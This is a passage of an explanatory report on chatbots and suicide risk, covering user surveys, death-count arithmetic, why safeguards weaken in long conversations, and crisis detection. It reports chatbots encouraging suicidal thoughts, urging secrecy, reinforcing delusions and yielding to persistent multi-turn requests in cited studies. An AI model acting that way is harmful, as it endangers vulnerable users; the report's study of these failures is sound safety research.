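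Many people turn to a chatbot because they already avoid telling other people about their problems. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason, which 62% gave, was that they did not want to burden or worry another person. Only 31% said they could not afford professional help, and 71% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so most of them had someone they could have told.

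Whom a chatbot suggests contacting may affect whether the user contacts anyone. Participants whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of saying that they later contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support were very common, and nearly everyone who had received one approved of it, but they had no detectable link with contacting anybody. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's chats doesn't separate crisis lines from people he knew, which would make it more informative if this finding holds up. However, the survey questioned people only once and relied on their memory. The link may also arise because people with close friends mention them more, hear them suggested more and call them more.

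In a study by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of participants reported that a chatbot had done at least one of the following: encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 67% among those who had actively thought about killing themselves in the past year and 44% among the rest. But the measure counts discouraging people from talking to others and reinforcing delusions in the same score, so it cannot show which of them accounts for the gap.

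Secrecy often involves a mistaken belief. Van Orden and colleagues think that people who see themselves as a liability to others are almost always wrong, and perhaps always. They also think therapy can correct the belief, which makes it quite unlike a delusion. A chatbot that agrees with Daniel that his sister is better off not knowing may well be endorsing this kind of mistake.

But people can have well-founded reasons for keeping quiet. One participant in the survey feared being admitted to hospital because nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. About a fifth of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. Saltz and Leibowicz add that some people avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that emergency intervention can be risky for minorities who face police violence. Correcting false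 beliefs would not help someone with a fear like this. A good reply would take the fear seriously and help them find someone safe to tell.

Delusion reinforcement can also isolate people. If Miriam withdraws from her friends, nobody is left to tell her that the forecast is just an ordinary forecast. Daniel already knows what is real, but withdrawing would cut him off from the people who might notice that something is wrong and visit him.

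### Praise of death

Nobody appears to have tested whether a chatbot that calls death beautiful or peaceful makes suicide more likely. The nearest evidence again comes from research on the media. In the 2020 meta-analysis, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides of all kinds rose by about 13% in the month or two after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. The usual explanation is that some readers identify with the person who died, and that the coverage makes suicide seem a more normal response to suffering.

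Other coverage seems to protect people. In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared Austrian newspaper articles with suicide rates in the areas where people read them. Rates tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. Newspaper readerships differ in many ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But in later randomised trials, stories of hope and recovery also slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers. These findings are a reason for a chatbot to keep talking about suicide and to describe it carefully.

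The 13% figure does not necessarily apply to chatbots. A newspaper has many readers, most of whom are in no danger. A chatbot may talk for hours with one person who has just described a plan, using language it has picked up from them, so its effect on that person could be much larger than a newspaper's. But fame may account for much of the effect in the news studies, and a chatbot can praise death without mentioning anyone famous.

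Klonsky and May's theory suggests two ways in which praise of death could add to the danger. If a chatbot presents death as the only peace available, it reinforces the hopelessness that helps to produce suicidal thoughts. If it tells a user that he does not owe his parents his survival, as the Raines allege ChatGPT told Adam, it weakens one of the ties that may be outweighing his pain. Van Orden and colleagues also cite a study in which people who had seriously considered suicide without acting on it were more afraid of it than people who had acted. Praise that makes death less frightening might therefore increase a person's capability for suicide as well as their desire for it.

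Most encouragement of suicide doesn't depend on false beliefs. "Death is beautiful" is a value judgement that evidence can't refute. Whether a son owes his parents his survival is a moral question. A despairing person's certainty that nothing will improve is a prediction and often wrong, so a chatbot that agrees with it may be endorsing an error, but even a factually accurate reply could do harm through its tone. The promise of a reunion after death is harder to classify. Many people believe in one as part of an ordinary religious faith, but a user who expects to join a fictional character in the character's world may be deluded.

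### What a count of deaths can prove

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press stories, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most frequently reported outcome, but it also cautions that such stories are not validated measurements. The growing list of reported deaths does not by its length prove that chatbots cause suicide, as a rough calculation shows.

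Suppose that ChatGPT had no effect on suicide at all. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, adjusted for age. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. So:

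1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 106,800 deaths a year, or about 2,050 a week.

That is the number of ChatGPT users one would expect to die by suicide each week if the product did not affect anyone's risk. The figure is approximate because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population, and WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that countries with about 61% of the world's suicides lack records good enough to use directly. Under-reporting is also likely, so the true figure could be higher.

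Most of those 2,050 people would never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, whereas the people in the lawsuits talked about it at length. But even among users who do mention it, there would probably be many suicides to which ChatGPT contributed nothing. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is now 1.8 million people if that estimate still holds. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If all 1.8 million were at that level of risk, about 500 to 700 of them would die each week. Many of them surely are not, but even if only a tenth were, about 50 to 70 people a week would die soon after telling ChatGPT about a plan or intention, with no contribution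 from ChatGPT.

A few dozen or even a few hundred known cases would show neither that chatbots raise the suicide rate nor that they are harmless. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause more than 1,000 extra deaths a year, many times the number of lawsuits. Counting deaths would not reveal an increase that small, or a reduction of the same size.

Unlike a count of messages, a transcript can show whether a user already had a piece of information before the chatbot gave it, and whether a reply came just before a change of plan. When Adam Raine proposed leaving a sign for someone to find, ChatGPT asked him not to. That exchange is stronger evidence of influence than the length of his chat history because it concerns a particular decision.

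A transcript still cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Forkmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 365 long-term studies in which every known risk factor predicted suicidal behaviour only weakly, and prediction had not improved in 50 years. If researchers with full clinical records cannot predict who will attempt suicide, a reader of chat logs cannot be very confident about who would have survived. Comparing the logs in the lawsuits with those of people who had similar conversations and lived would help. There must be far more such people, but the AI companies hold most of their logs.

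No controlled or population study seems to have measured suicide as an outcome of using a general-purpose chatbot, partly because such a study would have to be very large. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% change in a death rate of 8.9 per 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 17 million people in each of two groups for a year. Suicide attempts among high-risk patients would be much more practical to study. About a quarter of the patients whom Forkmann's group followed attempted suicide within a year. At that rate, about 1,100 patients in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 20%. Assigning anyone to a chatbot that researchers expected to do harm would be unethical, but they could compare an ordinary chatbot with one designed to be safer.

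Most existing studies collect people's reports of their chatbot use and their mood at the same time. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 3,466 American teenagers in which 13.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The figure is worrying, but it relies on the teenagers' own judgement of what counts as encouragement. Nagata and colleagues also describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study did not examine suicide, but it suggests that some of the link between heavy chatbot use and distress exists because distressed people seek chatbots out.

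### People who say a chatbot helped

Some users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika and published the results in 2024. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may be right, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it, and the families in the lawsuits face the same difficulty.

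In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 107 people said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them when they used AI, and 65 of them said that AI helped with this often or almost every time. Across the whole sample, 75% often found their conversations helpful or relieving, and 3% often found them harmful, destabilising or worsening. Of all the chatbot behaviours in the survey, helping people organise their thoughts had the strongest link with having put off acting on an urge.

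People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit as everyone else, but they also reported relying on the chatbot more, having more destabilising experiences and receiving more of the harmful replies described above. Chatbots may give suicidal users worse replies, the same reply may do more harm to someone in crisis, or people in distress may remember their conversations more negatively.

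Clinical trials do little to settle whether chatbots add to suicide risk. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, an October 2026 paper about a mental health chatbot, mentions a few studies in which AI tools built for mental health improved people's symptoms. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that such trials tend to exclude people at high risk, and that they test specialised products, while most people in a crisis use whatever general chatbot they already have.

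Surveys of users have a further bias, because they can include people whom a chatbot helped through a bad night but not people who died after a conversation with one. Wrongful-death suits have the opposite bias, since they begin only when someone has died. Researchers can't tell from either source whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

Still, some people say chatbots helped them, which is another reason not to make chatbots refuse to discuss suicide altogether. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

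## Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

Adam Raine's chats contained many referrals to crisis lines and also, his parents allege, technical help with suicide. OpenAI has partly explained how the same chatbot could produce both. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave no figures for how often ChatGPT recommends a hotline early in a conversation and later violates its safeguards, or how long a conversation must be before this happens.

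Talking to a chatbot doesn't change the underlying model, so its training doesn't wear off during a chat, as the word "degrade" could suggest. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model writes a reply that fits it. A model that refuses a request in a new chat may answer the same request at the end of a long one because it is continuing a different text. Several features of the longer text could cause this.

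### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that models get little training on long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) note that developers mostly train models on single harmful requests and judge each reply in isolation. This teaches a model to refuse a harmful opening message, but may never teach it to refuse one that comes after 200 friendly messages. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, which would require training two copies of a model that differ only in the length of their training conversations.

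A chatbot may also repeat earlier concessions because its own replies are part of the text it continues. If it has already agreed that Daniel needn't tell his sister this week, agreeing again fits the conversation better than urging him to call her. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers wrote eight series of five messages in which a user's risk of suicide became steadily clearer, and sent them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. In ordinary conversations, the chatbots recommended suitable real-world help in time in 12 of 24 cases. When the researchers put all the user's messages so far into one prompt, without the chatbot's replies, the figure rose to 21 of 24, although ChatGPT did equally well either way. Leaving out the replies could explain the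 improvement, but so could an instruction in the prompt to consider everything the user had said.

A developer's instructions to the model could also lose influence, because they usually come at the start and make up a tiny part of the text after hundreds of messages. This explanation has the best evidence so far, which comes from *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 49 models and eight clinicians judged whether a statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The statement followed 0 to 200 earlier messages, taken from real psychotherapy sessions and invented conversations. The researchers measured performance with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

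The clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no earlier messages and with 200. Every family of models got worse as the conversation grew, although eight of the nine commercial models still beat the clinicians at 200 messages. The researchers then repeated the instructions for 12 leading models. The typical model regained 89% of its lost performance in therapy conversations but only 38% in conversations designed to undermine its safeguards, so fading instructions can't fully explain the decline there. The decline also depended on what the earlier messages were about, so length alone did not account for it.

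A fourth possible cause is a change in the character that the model plays. Training teaches a model to write as a helpful, careful assistant, but it can also write as many other characters, and a conversation may gradually shift it toward one of them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three models in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. By comparing the average activations for these roles with those for the ordinary assistant, they found a direction that indicates how assistant-like the model is at any moment. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it.

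In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the model's activations could move reduced the problem. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the result improved, but it comes from a single simulated conversation about suicide. On a companion app, the model doesn't have to drift, because it is already playing a character when the conversation starts.

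Finally, a conversation can become dangerous gradually. Daniel might say that he is too tired to see his sister, then that he would rather not talk to her this month, then that she doesn't need to know how he feels. Each reply that goes along with him is only slightly worse than the last. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* argues that a conversation can become destructive in this way even if no single exchange crosses a safety threshold. The paper doesn't test this claim with an experiment, and testing it is hard because conversations usually become longer and more extreme at the same time. Signs of distress can also appear a little at a time. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested six models, and all of them responded more weakly when the signs appeared this way.

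### How small risks add up

Even if a model never got any worse, a long conversation would give it more chances to fail. Suppose that each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and that the replies are independent, so that one harmful reply makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that any given reply is harmless is 0.995. Over 200 turns, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

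1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.367 = 0.633, or about 63%.

Over 20 turns, the chance of at least one failure would be just under 10%. To bring the chance over 200 turns below 5%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one reply in 3,900. A test of 1,000 separate prompts would probably find no failures at that rate, so it could not confirm that the developer had succeeded.

Longer conversations will contain more failures even if the model is equally reliable throughout, because they have more replies. To show that a safeguard has weakened, researchers need to find that late replies are more likely to be harmful than early ones.

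Real replies are not independent, as a study of self-treatment illustrates. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn conversations, using eight models and 500 invented, physician-reviewed scenarios. In each scenario, the user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for advice about medication. The user's next two messages pursue the same goal and are identical for every model. The study does not concern suicide, but as in Daniel's case, the user has announced a dangerous plan that a safe chatbot would decline to help carry out.

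The share of replies that were unsafe rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. The second turn accounted for most of these failures, so safeguards can fail even in a short conversation. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of two physicians 94.3% of the time on a sample of 400 conversations.

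In the study, the safety of a conversation's third reply was correlated with that of its earlier replies. Among the 1,350 conversations that began safely and had not become unsafe by the second turn, the third reply was unsafe about 17% of the time. In the other 2,650, nearly all of which already contained an unsafe reply, it was unsafe about 72% of the time. This could be because an unsafe reply makes later ones more likely. But some models and scenarios are also much riskier than others, so unsafe replies would cluster in certain conversations even if no reply influenced the next.

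If harmful replies came in runs of ten while the average rate stayed at 0.5%, only about 10% of 200-turn conversations would contain any. But a user in one of those conversations would be in much more danger after ten harmful replies in a row than after one. By contrast, if the rate began at 0.5% and doubled every 50 turns, about 98% of 200-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply.

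The chatbot's replies also affect whether a user continues the conversation. If the chatbot persuades Daniel to call his sister, the conversation may end, but if it agrees to keep his thoughts private, he has a reason to keep typing.

### Longer tests on other subjects

Salmani and Lewis measured how safe a model's replies were at each point in much longer conversations. A second copy of the same model played a user who persisted with a harmful request. The two requests were for specialised medical advice and dangerous information about weapons, so neither concerned suicide. The conversations were 11 or 101 turns long, counting messages from both sides, so the chatbot replied six times in the short ones and 51 times in the long ones.

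For the short conversations, they had each side write two alternative messages at every step and followed every branch. The number of branches doubles with each message, which made this impossible for the long conversations, so they instead sampled 2,500 separate paths for each combination of model and request. A classifier, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the share it labelled safe, with the medical request first and the weapons request second.

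| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% / 100% | 46% / 55% | 28% / 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% / 100% | 43% / 61% | 22% / 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% / 100% | 38% / 52% | 15% / 36% |

These rates are for individual replies, so the decline is more than the result of longer conversations giving the chatbot more chances to fail. Much of it happened within the first six replies. The classifier rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse, so the decline was not simply a reaction to more aggressive messages. This suggests that the earlier conversation was affecting the model. But a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful goal, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have separated the effect of length from the effects of persistence or precedent.

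The test is also harsher than most conversations about suicide. The simulated user sought one forbidden answer throughout, whereas a suicidal person may talk about work for an hour, ask for something dangerous, and then change the subject. All three models were fairly small and can be downloaded by anyone, and the experiment did not include the extra classifiers that a commercial chatbot may have. Its percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT fails, but they are good evidence that a model's first reply does little to predict its fiftieth.

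A model can abandon a sound position under much gentler pressure. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice clinical questions. They asked each model to choose between two options, then suggested another wrong answer at each turn, rather than showing all the options at once. Each suggestion gave the model another opportunity to switch, so the chance that it would switch at some point grew with every turn. The researchers call the resulting loss a "conversation tax".

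The loss was larger when the model had to keep saying that none of the answers was right. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, models lost an average of 16.4 percentage points when defending a correct answer and 32.4 points when defending "none of the above". On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when defending a correct answer but 29.5 when defending "none of the above". A refusal also withholds an answer, so it may be similarly hard to maintain. That is the only resemblance, because these were exam questions and a wrong choice endangered nobody.

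### Tests about suicide

Kalinich and colleagues tested whether models recognised suicidal thoughts when told to look for them, which is different from replying well to a suicidal user. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examined models' replies, using real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, connected with their chatbot use. Each test gave a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and collected the model's reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 kinds of behaviour. Its judgements agreed with human ones about 78% of the time.

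When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. When the researchers included another 350 messages of the earlier conversation, the failure rate rose to 41.1%. Overall, each additional 100 messages lowered the share of replies that discouraged harm to the user or others by about four percentage points. The effect of length remained after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

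With the extra messages, the models became less protective, but the share of replies that actively facilitated harm did not clearly change. This matches only part of OpenAI's description. However, such replies were rare, making up less than 1% of GPT-5.4's replies in the main test, so a small increase would have been easy to miss. The researchers also recruited people who had been through delusional episodes, so their findings may not apply to someone like Daniel.

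OpenAI says it has reduced this problem, and in October 2025 it estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It based the test on real situations and chose conversations in which a model was likely to fail, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. This is the only long-conversation result cited here that directly concerns requests for information about suicide or self-harm.

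The announcement does not give the length of the conversations or specify what the 95% is a percentage of. If it refers to whole conversations, fewer than one in 20 of these very difficult cases went wrong. If it refers to single replies, and failures were independent, a 5% failure rate would make at least one bad reply more likely than not within 14 turns. The test covered requests for instructions, so a chatbot could pass it and still advise a user to keep his suicidal thoughts secret.

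There is some evidence that a purpose-built safeguard can avoid the decline. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that monitors risk across a whole conversation. It detected risk about as well in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in those of up to ten. But 18 turns is short compared with the conversations in the lawsuits, and similar results over such a narrow range don't establish that the system would detect risk as well over hundreds of turns.

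### How a delusion grows over a conversation

Daniel's chatbot has to abandon something it learned in training before it will tell him about suicide methods, but Miriam's can reinforce her delusion without ever giving an answer it was trained to refuse. If she asks whether a forecaster's choice of words was unusual, the chatbot can reasonably answer. It goes wrong when it treats its answer as established and builds on it. After a few weeks, she and the chatbot may have developed a detailed story about the broadcaster together. A safeguard has to notice that the story is false and interrupt it, usually without a dangerous request as a warning.

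The chatbot's own earlier replies seem to be especially important here. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how false beliefs grow in conversations between people and chatbots, found that the strongest force sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with what it had already said. Consistency is normally desirable, and developers try to improve it. A chatbot that forgot its earlier replies would be irritating to use, but it would also be less able to help build a delusion.

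*AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise found that long conversations could increase delusion-related language from turn to turn. Giving the model a running score of that language reduced or reversed the increase. Moore and colleagues found that each additional 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the share expressing a personal bond with the user by about six. They found no clear change in sycophancy, so a delusion can grow if the chatbot keeps adding to the story, even without increasing flattery.

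A personal bond can also prolong the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that expressions of affection and intimacy were associated with extremely long conversations. This could matter for suicide as well as delusions, since Setzer spent months talking to a character he loved. The direction of causation is uncertain, because people already attached to a chatbot will talk to it longer.

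*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on delusions and harmful plans together. A clinician wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns, each in four phases. The invented user begins with loneliness, curiosity or anxiety, starts to see patterns, becomes convinced of a delusion and withdraws from other people, and finally asks for help with a plan based on it. The plans involved self-harm in some scenarios, and financial ruin, property damage or isolation in others. The researchers ran all 16 on eight models and had GPT-4o mini score the replies.

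Replies scored from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with it or elaborating on it. The average was 0.91, close to the score of 1 for carrying on without doing either. On a similar scale for helping with the harmful plan, the average was 0.69. The models suggested professional or social support in 37% of the replies where it would have been appropriate, and never did in 51 of the 128 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst.

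Models that did well tended to question the delusion early. In one conversation, a model suggested getting help and kept suggesting it, more urgently as the user got worse. A model's earlier replies can therefore protect a user as well as endanger them. The study cannot isolate the effect of length, because the user's messages also became more extreme as the conversation went on. Those messages followed a fixed script, so a good reply could not change the user's mind.

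Au Yeung and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between confirming delusions and enabling harm, where 1 would mean that the two scores always rise together. They suggest that a model may have to detect the delusion before it can detect the danger. That makes sense for their scenarios, where the harmful plan grows out of the delusion. It doesn't follow that a chatbot that confirms Miriam's beliefs will also give Daniel information about methods, since Daniel has no delusion. None of the 16 scenarios separates the two harms by including a suicidal user without false beliefs. Some of the correlation may also arise because one model gave both scores, or because a generally safer chatbot does better on both.

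Some other results suggest that models handle the two dangers differently. They offered help relatively often in a scenario about suicide, but much less often when the danger was isolation or financial ruin. They were particularly unlikely to offer it to users who, like Miriam, saw personal messages in ordinary events. In those scenarios, the models offered help an average of 0.69 times out of a possible six, even though they confirmed these delusions less than the other kinds.

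Starting a new chat would also affect Daniel and Miriam differently. It would remove the story that Miriam and her chatbot had built, unless a memory feature carried it over. For Daniel, it would remove any concessions the chatbot had made, but also his statement that he was suicidal, so the chatbot would respond to his next question without that context. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was researching ways for ChatGPT to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

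## Why chatbots miss a suicidal crisis or fail to act on it

Suppose Daniel starts a new chat and asks for help writing an advert for his guitar, adding that he won't need the guitar after this month. He doesn't mention suicide, and the request itself is harmless. Whether anyone notices that he may be in danger depends on a series of steps, which differ somewhat between companies.

The model receives his message together with the chat so far, the developer's instructions and anything the product has stored about him. It may reply with a question about the remark, or it may just write the advert. Meanwhile, a classifier scores the message for self-harm, say at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the product does nothing in response to the score. If the score had been 0.6, the product might have shown a helpline number or sent the chat to a human reviewer.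 Classifiers can also check the chatbot's replies. OpenAI automatically blocks ChatGPT replies that its classifiers flag as going against the model's safety training.

The model and the classifier can respond differently to the same message. The model might answer Daniel's remark with concern while the classifier scores it near zero, so he gets a kind reply but no reviewer sees the chat. Or the classifier might flag the message while the model replies with a cheerful description of the guitar.

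A system like this can fail Daniel by missing the signs of a crisis, by detecting them and doing nothing useful, or by detecting them and withdrawing from him. Lowering the detection threshold helps only with missed signs, and it could make withdrawal more common because the product would treat more conversations as dangerous.

### Signals hidden in ordinary messages

Most early tests of crisis detection, several of which Peart and colleagues summarise, gave a model one message containing a clear sign of risk. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to several models. The models consistently avoided directly answering the most dangerous questions, but their answers did not become more cautious as the risk rose. In another 2025 test, a user mentioned a recent misfortune and then asked a factual question with an obvious bearing on suicide. Across this and other mental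 health scenarios, models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 7% for human therapists.

Chatbots were much worse at detecting suicidal thoughts when users expressed them indirectly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones. Other researchers simulated 15-turn conversations in which the user hinted at suicide through details whose meaning depends on the user's culture. Newer models seem to do better at this. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%, which is still less than half.

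Mental health staff miss these signs too. Peart and colleagues cite a British study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. So a chatbot that recognised these signs as well as a clinician would still miss many people who later die by suicide.

A fictional or academic frame also hides signs of a crisis, by supplying an innocent reason for the message. A suicidal person can give such a reason, as Adam Raine did according to both his parents and OpenAI, and the chatbot usually can't check whether it is true. Novelists and students ask about suicide too, and a model that treated all of them as suicidal would be wrong nearly every time.

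Developers can avoid part of this problem by withholding technical details about suicide methods from everyone. Novelists rarely need these details, and the rule does not depend on working out who is asking. However, the system still has to recognise that a user is at risk in order to direct them to a person who could help.

The risk in an image is hard to assess because its meaning often depends on the conversation around it. A classifier that checks for injuries may not flag a photograph that shows none, even if the user has just explained what the photograph is for. The Raines say that Adam's last photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk.

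In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold can catch messages that score just below the current one. Catching a message that scores zero takes a better classifier, or one that reads more of the conversation, because a threshold low enough to catch it would flag everything.

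### Signals spread over a conversation

Daniel might also reveal his state of mind a little at a time. He might mention that he sleeps badly, then that he has stopped eating lunch, then that he can't concentrate, each time while asking for something else. In the study by Liu and colleagues, chatbots did better when they received all of a user's messages in one prompt, but that prompt also included an instruction to consider everything the user had said. Either change could have caused the improvement. Peart and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to separate the two.

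Researchers worked with three mental health support workers in London to write a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday matters, such as what to cook and how to reply to a friend. They made nine scenarios by adding five remarks that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at low, medium or high strength. None of the remarks stated a crisis, such as a plan to end one's life. In one version, the user made all five remarks in the last message. In the other, the user made one remark in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The rest of the conversation was the same.

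Two of the support workers independently decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each scenario. The options ranged from ignoring the distress, to suggesting or urging support, to putting the user's safety before the task. When they disagreed, the researchers used the weaker response as the standard. The table shows the share of final replies that met the standard.

| Model | All five remarks in one message | Remarks spread over the conversation |
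|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out, with one of them expecting a weaker response in one scenario. But the share of replies in which Grok 4.3 ignored the user's distress rose from 1% to 57%. GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted more than a suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios.

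This is good evidence that spreading out the same information weakens a model's response, since little else differed. The researchers had lightly edited the remarks to make the combined message read naturally, but the effect remained in all six models with the original wording.

The percentages are less certain. The researchers scored only the reply to the last message, so a model could have scored badly if it had urged the user to see a doctor ten messages earlier and did not repeat the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies, and the two models with the best scores were also Claude models. A researcher who scored 80 of the replies without knowing which version they came from agreed closely with Sonnet's scores, which makes a large bias unlikely. The models also ran without the classifiers, memory and instructions that a finished product adds, so the study tests the model's own reading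 of a conversation, not the whole system.

Peart and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on explicit crises because these are easier to write into a policy, test and defend afterwards. They also point to differences in the companies' published rules. Anthropic asks Claude to offer information the user would want but hasn't requested, while OpenAI instructs its models in its Model Spec never to override what the user has asked for. If these rules explain the difference, a model following OpenAI's might respond to a message that is mostly about distress but ignore the same distress when it accompanies a question about dinner. The researchers propose testing this by giving one model two different sets of instructions. The explanation is a guess until someone runs that test, and both Claude models also got worse when the remarks were spread out.

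### Notes that carry over to the next chat

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, a feature for users who reveal that they are in danger in one chat and then start another. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT receives them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time. It also retrained ChatGPT to notice danger that becomes clear gradually and to use the notes when deciding what to refuse or where to direct the user.

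OpenAI tested the changes on difficult invented conversations. It reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in a test across several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

The company did not publish the scores before or after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Assuming that the company means a proportional rise in the share of safe replies, the older version scored at most 67% in long conversations, because a 50% rise from any higher score would exceed 100%. It therefore failed at least a third of those tests and, by the same reasoning, at least 28% of the tests across several conversations.

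Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. The two tests probably used different cases, and the newer one concentrated on danger that emerges over time. A high score on one set of hard conversations may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another.

The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note wrongly records that a novelist is suicidal, ChatGPT may treat the novelist as a suicide risk in later chats too. OpenAI found that the notes made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in everyday conversations, but that test would reveal little about the few users with an incorrect note.

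### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier raises far more false alarms than real ones when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 500 of every million messages carry a sign of suicidal thoughts or intent, which matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.05%. Suppose also that a classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the messages with a sign, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of the rest. Both figures are invented. Then:

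- It flags 500 × 0.95 = 475 of the messages that carry a sign, and misses 25.
- It also flags 999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995 messages that carry none.
- Of the 10,470 alarms, 475 ÷ 10,470 = 4.5% are real.

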